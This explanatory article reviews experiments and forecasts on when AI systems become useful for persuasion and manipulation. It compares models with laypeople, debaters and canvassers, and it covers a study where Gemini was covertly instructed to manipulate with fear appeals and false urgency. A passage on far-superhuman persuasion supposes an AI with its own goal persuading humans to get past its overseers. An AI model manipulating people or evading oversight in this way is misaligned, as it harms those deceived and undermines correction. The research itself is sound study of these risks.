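# When AI systems could become useful for manipulation: forecasts, evidence and uncertainty

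## What would count as a useful capability for manipulation?

Hundreds of millions of people now hold written conversations with chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. Researchers have tested in a growing number of experiments whether such conversations change what people believe and do, and found that they do, at least for a while and at least among paid participants. The forecasting question is when AI systems will influence people well enough to be useful to a manipulator. The manipulator could be a fraudster, a political campaign or a government. Some AI safety researchers also worry that it could be an AI system with a goal of its own.

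The date when AI becomes useful for manipulation depends on what "useful" means. A program that fools one target in a thousand can be enough for a fraudster, while a political campaign needs one that wins voters more cheaply than its own staff can. By 2026, AI systems had met some of the possible standards in experiments. There is no agreed way to measure others, and careful people can disagree about whether the same experiment shows that AI is already useful for manipulation.

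### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a vulnerability. Manipulation by conversation is therefore only one kind of persuasion.

The distinction follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system persuades rationally when it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.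 Deception is only one form of manipulation, since someone can also manipulate a person by playing on their guilt, without creating any false beliefs.

(Usage varies, which causes some confusion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, keeps the word "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, so that manipulation falls outside it altogether.)

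El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. The paper also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, even if the manipulation fails. Outcome harm comes from what the person does as a result of being influenced, and honest argument can cause it too. For instance, someone might adopt a healthier diet for good reasons and then develop an eating disorder.

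Outcomes alone do not show whether an AI system influenced people through manipulation or by other means. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain, the United States and India discuss a public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques with some participants, while with others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A second AI model found at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in 30.3% of replies under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how many people changed their view, signed a petition or gave money.

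Researchers distinguish propensity, which is how often a model attempts manipulation, from efficacy, which is how often the attempt changes a belief or an action. Most of the available evidence concerns the efficacy of persuasion in general, rather than manipulation specifically. This limitation matters less for judging usefulness, because a manipulator wants to change what the target believes or does and has no particular reason to care whether the argument is sound. It matters much more to people who have to detect or forbid manipulation.

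### How an experiment yields a persuasive effect

Most experiments on opinion use roughly the same design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to chat with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the treated group's average final rating minus the control group's.

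Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the conversation. With enough people, the groups are similar in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them. The control group accounts for changes in ratings that happen without any persuasion, such as those caused by second thoughts or by answering twice.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 48. The control group ends at 50 and the treated group at 58. The persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points (pp). The treated group rose by 10 points, but the effect excludes 2 of them because the control group also rose by 2.

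The effect of 8 pp is an estimate from one sample of people, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. Suppose each group has 500 people and their final ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 4.9 to 11.1 pp. If the researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true average effect. An analyst can narrow the interval by using the ratings from before the conversation, because people who start high tend to end high and that predictable part can be subtracted. If the starting ratings account for 64% of the variance in the final ones, the interval shrinks to about 6.1 to 9.9 pp.

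Published figures are not always comparable. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided information, so their results compare an AI system with those cards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured the change in participants from before to after the conversation. They left out a control conversation because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in control participants. Comparing such figures without checking what each one measures can easily suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

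An average effect of 8 percentage points is compatible with different numbers of people changing sides. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, in which case a person at 20 is now at 28 and still opposed, and only people just below the midpoint crossed it. Nine people in ten may have stayed where they were while the tenth swung by 80 points. Or the people who already agreed may have come to agree more, and no one changed sides. Simon illustrates a shift of about 10 points with a person who mildly dislikes the idea of beer, talks to the barman, and leaves feeling lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

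Persuasion attempts with similar average effects can differ in how many people they move a long way. Costello and colleagues had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. But 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The average is what matters to someone trying to make a rumour seem slightly more plausible to the public, whereas a cult recruiter would care about the people who moved far.

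Some researchers therefore count how many people change sides. Akbulut and colleagues record a "belief flip" when someone who starts on the opposing side of the midpoint ends on the model's side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of initial opponents supported the assigned position after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with various groups of human persuaders. A raw share like this also needs its own control group, because some people's answers cross the midpoint without any persuasion.

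### Five thresholds

This section distinguishes five thresholds, ordered roughly from least to most demanding. The order does not hold for every user, as the case of fraud will show.

Lay parity is the threshold at which AI persuades as well as ordinary people do. It would be useful to an operator who already pays ordinary people to talk, such as a fraud ring that employs typists or a state agency that employs online commenters. A machine that only matches the staff still helps, because it costs less to run and never tires. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists both advantages. To show parity, researchers need to measure how persuasive ordinary people are with the same task, the same issues and the same kind of audience. The AI effect has to match that baseline, and the confidence interval on the difference has to be narrow enough to exclude a meaningful human lead. A small study that finds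 "no significant difference" is not enough, because its interval may be too wide. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI systems are often at least as effective as non-experts in experiments.

AI reaches expert level in text when it persuades better than skilled people in written conversation. This threshold would matter to a campaign or a fundraising company because AI could then replace its professionals as well as its volunteers. The experts in the test need preparation and a reason to try hard, because outperforming people who made little effort wouldn't show that AI had reached this level. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers under such conditions. These results don't establish whether AI would also outperform people who persuade in person or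 by telephone, or who are trying to persuade an old friend.

AI influence reaches practical usefulness when it works outside experiments at a cost that makes an operator prefer it to existing methods. A campaign can measure this by the cost per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 for AI persuasion, against $100 for traditional methods. A campaign's actual spending, or a field trial that counted votes, donations or payments, would be better evidence than this calculation. Tadepalli (2026) also looks for evidence in real use, arguing in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world has access to the technology, so its effects should be visible if it worked as well as the experiments suggest.

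A fraudster, by contrast, can profit even if very few people respond. Suppose a program contacts 10,000 people at 10 cents each and one in a thousand sends $500. The fraudster spends $1,000 and takes in $5,000, yet an experiment measuring the average effect across those 10,000 people would find almost none. AI can therefore become useful to a fraudster well before it reaches lay parity, while it may still not be useful to a campaign after it has passed expert level in text.

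The severe-harm threshold is a level defined in a developer's safety framework at which manipulation could cause large-scale harm. A safety framework is an AI company's written plan for managing the risks of more capable models, and each company chooses its own wording. The most likely user at this level is a state, or a group with similar resources, that wants to sway an election or damage public order in another country.

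It is much less clear what observation would show that a model had reached this level, because no ethics board will let researchers cause the harm in order to measure it. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues worked with invented funds, food supplements and small bonus payments. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) was still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. In practice, the observation will probably be a company's own announcement that its model has reached the level, and the company may make that announcement as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one model under stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A similar announcement about manipulation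 would be evidence of the company's uncertainty as much as of the model's ability.

Far-superhuman persuasion is the ability to reliably persuade most people on matters where no human could. A dictator would want it. It also appears in scenarios where an AI system pursuing its own goal has to get past the people who oversee it. Tadepalli points out that an AI system that cannot yet act in the world alone might convince humans to act for it. Such a system may need far less persuasive ability than this, since an ordinary human can persuade one tired engineer. *Artificial Influence* gives reasons to expect AI to outdo human persuaders, among them that it can draft many replies and pick the most promising, but these reasons don't establish how large the advantage would be. A convincing demonstration would be a controlled trial in which most participants gave up a well-informed commitment that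 required sacrifice and that skilled humans had failed to shift at all. There is no agreed test of this kind.

### Three ways to forecast a capability

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a measured trend. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Turning this into a date also requires a growth rate for computing power. If it rose tenfold every two years, a rate chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, the effect would grow by about 0.8 points a year, and a further 5 points would take a little over six years.

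Factors other than computing power may be driving the result. In the same experiments, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 percentage points because of their post-training, the training that follows the initial large-scale phase and shapes how a model behaves in conversation. That difference is larger than the gain the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Extrapolation also requires measurements, which exist for stated agreement in paid experiments but hardly at all for the severe-harm threshold.

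Where no measured trend exists, people reason from a scenario, assuming a course of events and working out its consequences. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A scenario writer might take the last of these and ask how soon such systems would learn to persuade far better than people. This can show dependencies that a trend line leaves out. But a scenario comes true only if every step does, so one with three steps that each have a 70% chance comes true only about a third of the time, even if it reads as plausible.

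Forecasts can also come from asking people for probabilities, in a survey of experts or a forecasting tournament. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that AI will pass some threshold by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance by the end of 2038. The median date is the end of 2030, because the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen by then or not. The period from the end of 2027 to the end of 2038 is a 60% probability interval, because it holds the middle 60% of the forecaster's probability. The last 20% covers later dates and the possibility that the event never happens. This interval expresses a person's uncertainty about the future, whereas the confidence interval around an experimental result expresses only the noise from sampling some people and not others.

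A panel's median is the middle value of its forecasters' own median dates. If five forecasters give median dates of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2040 and never, the panel's median is 2030, and a reader who sees only that date will not know that one of the five answered "never".

All such numbers depend on resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. In an October 2023 post reproduced by Tadepalli, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no date and no test. Tadepalli writes that on paper the leading AI systems are already superhuman at persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts mass persuasion and relationship-building as persuasion too, and reserves "genuinely superhuman" for systems better than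 the best human persuaders. He places current systems between the median person and the median professional. Both rely on the same 2026 experiments and think that real-world influence lags behind the experimental results, so they disagree mostly about what counts as superhuman persuasion.

A forecasting question with usable criteria might be whether, by the end of 2028, a preregistered randomised experiment with at least 1,000 participants will show that an AI system changes opinions more than professional persuaders do in live spoken conversation. The 95% confidence interval on the difference would have to lie wholly above zero. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a professional. The question could also resolve "yes" even if no campaign had found a use for the system.

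## How persuasive are current systems compared with people?

In written conversation, AI systems had out-persuaded paid members of the public by mid-2025, and champion debaters and professional fundraisers by mid-2026. Earlier comparisons had mostly found AI and people about equally persuasive. Better models probably explain part of the change. Researchers also moved from testing single messages to live conversations, where AI can produce many arguments very quickly.

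### Ordinary people

Researchers were comparing human and machine persuaders before today's chatbots existed. In a 2023 review, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI agents about as persuasive as people overall. The review considered agents such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Early tests of large language models also found little difference. According to Linch, Anthropic found in 2024 that its Claude 3 models were roughly as persuasive as a human baseline.

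In a study published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4 into live written debates on political topics, with and without personal information about the opponent. GPT-4 was more likely than human persuaders to increase agreement, according to a summary of the study in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues also note a weakness of such experiments: the human persuaders usually had no money at stake.

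An experiment often cited under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, who shares the lead authorship, paid both quiz takers and human persuaders for success. In it, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while the rest could chat with a partner, either one of 354 human persuaders or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly told to push either the right answer or the wrong one, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker went along. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). These figures measure shares of answers rather than shifts in agreement.

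Claude's lead over human persuaders was 10.3 points when pushing the wrong answer and 3.5 when pushing the right one. It had less room to lead on right answers because human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, quiz takers scored 15.1 points lower when Claude tried to mislead them and 7.8 points lower when a human did.

The result does not hold for every model or every length of interaction. In a follow-up, people went along with DeepSeek v3 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question, and the difference was not statistically significant. The human figures came from the first experiment, so participants had not been randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person. Both models also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one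 point with each further question, which would leave it some 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline was clear only on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. In an exploratory analysis by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Those who had resisted a human persuader in the same way went on complying at about the same rate as before. This decline may not matter to a fraudster who needs a single payment, but it would be a problem for an operator who wants to keep someone's trust for months.

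The average result across studies of this kind is less favourable to AI. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for direct comparisons of language models with human persuaders up to May 2025 and found seven studies with usable statistics, covering 17,422 participants. They converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between the AI and human groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is an AI lead of half a point, with an interval from a human lead of 1.2 points to an AI lead of 2.3.

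This is decent evidence that AI systems are about as persuasive as lay people on average, because the interval excludes a human lead of any practical size. It is much weaker evidence about the best models of 2025, and weaker still about those of 2026. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven of the twelve, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. The results also varied far more than sampling noise would produce, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation to real differences between studies. They tried to account for those differences by format, topic and model family together, and found that AI did considerably worse against people in single messages than in conversations. But the same analysis ranked the GPT-3 family above the GPT-4 family and estimated six coefficients from only twelve data points, so it may be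 fitting noise, as they warn.

### Campaign advertisements

Political campaigns persuade mostly through advertising, so an advertisement is a natural baseline for political chatbots. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le ran an experiment with 12,988 people on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Some participants chatted with one of four models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Others watched a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate arguing for eligibility, and a control group saw nothing political. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and each model raised it more than the video did.

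On a second question, raising the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used the effect of an opposing advertisement from an earlier experiment, reweighted to match their new participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. The earlier experiment, which used older models, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer models therefore seem to have become more persuasive than people, although only the immigration result comes from a new randomised comparison.

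The two formats differ in more than who is persuading. In a typical chat, the model wrote more than 600 words over seven turns and could answer objections, which a one-minute video cannot do. A campaign could also show a video to a million people far more easily than it could get them to argue with a chatbot.

### Debaters and canvassers

By far the strongest evidence on experts comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). This is the June 2026 version of the paper that the previous section cited under its revised title. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, and gathered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

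In the first three experiments, participants gave the usual ratings before and after about 14 minutes of written argument over one of ten British policy proposals. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The AI partners were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

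Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance, and the four groups of persuaders had quite different amounts of help.

| Human persuaders | Pay and incentives | Preparation | Their persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; top prizes of £250 to £1,000; about £8 per conversation for results | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
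| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation for results | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public who competed in a three-week tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which proposals everyone would argue about, so the topics were the ones on which they expected to do best.

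The canvassers were experienced fundraisers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, yet they did no better than the tournament winners. They are a weaker test than their experience suggests, because canvassing is mostly done by speaking and they had to type. They also had only a week's notice, no practice on the platform and no payment per conversation for results.

Even the best individual human persuaders do not seem to have been more persuasive than AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, producing 318 estimates, with debaters who took part in both counted twice. The highest was 9.9 pp, compared with an AI average of 13.9 pp. Because a handful of conversations can't measure anyone's effect precisely, the method pulls each estimate towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without this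 adjustment, three persuaders scored above AI at the usual level of significance, but chance would produce about 16 such cases even if every persuader had only equalled AI.

AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The lead was wider among people who started out opposed, at 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement compared with 3.7 points at the 75th. The effects were much smaller when the researchers re-contacted participants five to ten months later.

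### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations. For each conversation, they could see how far it had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have said at any point. They had received no feedback on their persuasiveness earlier in the study.

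After eight hours of training, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp to 9.7 pp, the highest figure for any human group. The rise was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), though a real gain of about two points is still plausible. AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7). (The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, while the table uses an AI average across three experiments.) The short course did not close the gap, but the experiment did not test longer training, such as a year of practice with this sort of feedback.

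In the same experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and averaged 54 words, while AI replied in under a second and averaged 294 words. For some participants, the researchers delayed AI's replies by about 92 seconds and held them to roughly the debaters' length. This restricted AI and the coached debaters tied almost exactly, with a difference of 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 pp.

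AI's lead over experts came from how much it could say and how fast. With its length and speed limited, it was about as persuasive as a coached international debater, while costing little to run. An operator using AI in a chat window has no reason to impose those limits, but the lead may shrink or disappear where the channel itself restricts the length of messages or the pace of the exchange.

The platform's rules may also have slowed the human persuaders down, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody could paste text, a rule meant to stop humans from using AI, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could keep a file of prepared paragraphs and send 300 words at once. Since speed and length account for the AI's lead, these rules are probably the most important reason the experiment could understate what experts can do in writing.

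### Is it the number of claims?

Writing quickly and at length could help AI persuade people in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that AI is more persuasive because it can fit more fact-checkable claims into a conversation than a person can. Such a claim might be that another country tried the policy and its hospital waiting lists fell, but an opinion about fairness would not count.

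Much of the evidence fits this account. AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing the AI down also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well their partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between people and full-speed AI was under one point and no longer statistically significant.

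The 2025 experiments with 76,977 people had already linked making more claims to greater persuasion. Across eight persuasion strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.76 between a strategy's claim count and its persuasive effect, with a very wide interval (0.05 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 percentage points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

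This evidence doesn't establish that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. They randomised instructions, models and speed limits, each of which changes many things at once. A model that has to write 55 words instead of 294 makes fewer claims, but it also gives fewer examples, answers fewer objections and perhaps seems less authoritative. Any of these differences could explain the change in persuasion. The number of claims may even matter only because people take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case, whether or not they read it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot separate this from the possibility that every claim adds a little, or that more claims raise the chance of including one that a particular person finds convincing.

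Some of the numbers fit this account less well. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims than before, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four or five. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed-down AI should have been more persuasive than the debaters, but they tied. At the 2025 slope of 0.30 pp per claim, the 25 extra claims that AI made at full speed should have added 7.5 pp, but the gain was 4.2 pp. Different models and topics might explain the shortfall, or each further claim may add less than the one before. Multiplying the 2025 slope by the number of claims a faster model makes would overestimate its persuasive effect.

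Evidence also conflicts on whether telling models to use facts and evidence makes them more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that this instruction increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points compared with simply telling models to be persuasive. Chen and colleagues tried the same instruction and found no gain on average. With GPT-4.1, support moved less with the instruction (12.7 points) than without it (17.1 points). This doesn't refute the claim-density account, because asking for facts need not produce more of them in every model. But it does suggest that the instruction's benefit is less general than the 2025 results indicated.

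A competing explanation for AI's lead is that it sounds more certain. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the people it was compared with, and that this statistically accounted for part of its lead. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked their own data, AI had used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for them left its lead intact. Confident wording may have helped in a trivia quiz, where people want to know whether their partner knows the answer, but it doesn't seem to explain AI's lead in arguments about policy.

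If claims do persuade, they apparently don't need to be true. The number of accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of all claims predicted 89%. In one of the 2025 tests, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to make up its information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what lying can achieve. A better experiment on whether claims persuade, and whether their truth matters, would give participants replies of equal length at equal speed, varying the number of claims and their truth separately.

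### Donations

Because people give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey, Hackenburg and colleagues measured actual donations in their fourth experiment. Participants exchanged written messages with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, a method that had worked in earlier research.

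AI increased the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21 pence) compared with a control group, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 points. The difference was 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Slightly more people gave something after talking to AI, but most of the difference came from larger donations among those who gave.

Linch objects that these amounts were fractions of a pound, and that the result may not carry over to real donations. The firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. Someone giving away 60 pence of a bonus they received minutes ago may be much easier to persuade than someone handing £36 of their own money to a stranger. The objection casts less doubt on the comparison than on the size of the effect, since the canvassers faced the same small stakes and still raised less. But it's quite possible that the skills canvassers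 are paid for, such as overcoming people's reluctance to give larger sums, matter little when only pennies are at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the stakes were low and suggest testing large or recurring donations next.

The experiment makes it harder to dismiss the opinion results as politeness towards the researchers, since agreeing with a chatbot here meant giving something up. But the claim-density account may not extend to donations. Earlier research by some of the same authors found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, even though they were good at changing opinions.

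### Which thresholds these results date

AI had matched laypeople at persuasion in written conversation by late 2024. In the quiz experiment, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat people who had a financial incentive to win. AI may well have matched laypeople earlier in single messages, given how many comparisons in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 models. Neither date applies to every model, as DeepSeek's near-draw shows.

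The experiments establish that AI had reached expert level in text by the first half of 2026, at least for arguing with strangers about policy. It is unclear when it first did so, but it may have been a year earlier. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 percentage points in the earlier British experiments, compared with 8.3 for the elite debaters in theirs. The participants, topics and control conversations differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Such thresholds are hard to date because researchers have to recruit the experts, run the study and publish it, and by then the models are often several versions old.

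Whether AI systems would keep their lead in spoken debate is an open question, and the handicap experiment gives a reason to think they might not. The debaters typed 54 words in 95 seconds. Speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240. An AI system gains much less from speech, because it can talk only as fast as its listener can follow. If its lead comes from volume, a spoken contest might end in something like the tie that the researchers got by slowing the AI down. A human voice might also win trust that text cannot, but the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggests that such effects are modest. In those studies of people persuading people, political video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, sympathetic listening added nothing to persuasion in video conversations. None of these experiments tested other influences that come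 with meeting face to face, such as a person's status among those present.

A larger gap is that every pair in these experiments consisted of strangers. Much of the persuasion people encounter comes from friends, relatives, colleagues and doctors, and messages from someone we know can be unusually effective. An AI system that is more persuasive than a stranger in a debate might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative.

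Debaters and canvassers are only two kinds of expert. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, particularly when persuading someone takes weeks and depends partly on choosing whom to approach and when to stop. The people whom the AI and the experts tried to persuade had also volunteered for paid conversations, many of them more than once. AI's lead held in their first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but the data exclude people who would never agree to such a conversation.

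## What is known about manipulation, as distinct from open argument?

The experiments that relate persuasion to computing power, or compare AI with champion debaters, concern open argument about public policy. A manipulator may instead lie, exploit someone's feelings, or talk them into a choice that leaves them worse off. Far fewer experiments test these tactics. One is the quiz experiment described earlier, in which people lost money when they chose a wrong answer Claude had argued for. Claude misled them more often than paid humans did. The other laboratory studies didn't include human manipulators for comparison, so they can't show whether AI manipulates better than people do.

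### A hidden goal in politics, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest study, which comprised nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each person considered a public policy, as described earlier, divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other safer. For each of these subjects, about a third of participants read the one-sided cards. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to manipulate in half of the conversations and given only a hidden goal in the other half.

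The paper reports its results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 of the 502 people who began on the opposite side from the manipulative model ended on its side, so the odds of switching were 327 to 175, or 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. The ratio of the two odds is 3.44, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. The share who switched was 65% with the model and 35% with the cards, so people were less than twice as likely to switch with the model, even though the odds ratio was 3.44.

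The table gives the share of people with each outcome, then the odds ratio relative to the cards and its 95% interval. "Strengthened" means that someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the model's position moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46%; 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 49%; 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
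| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62%; 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 65%; 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41%; 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55%; 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Strengthened, policy | 47% | 55%; 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 56%; 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42%; 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 49%; 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50%; 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 59%; 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
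| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15%; 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 15%; 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60%; 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 62%; 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10%; 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 11%; 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

Gemini did much better than the cards in finance and somewhat better in policy. In health it did better only at getting people to change sides, and only when the researchers told it to manipulate. But these differences between topics depend partly on how good the cards were. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they strengthened the preferences of 58% of the people who already leaned their way, compared with 17% for the finance cards. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened more people's preferences in health (59%) than in finance (49%), yet its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and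 4.76 in finance. The odds ratios therefore don't show that people are several times easier to manipulate about money than about their health.

The effects on behaviour were smaller than those on stated beliefs. Gemini made people somewhat more likely to sign a petition, with odds ratios of 1.34 when it was told to manipulate them and 1.25 when it was given only the hidden goal, but its effect on political donations was not statistically significant. In finance, people could stake a small bonus on the portfolio they had just chosen, so the extra money they staked may reflect confidence in that choice.

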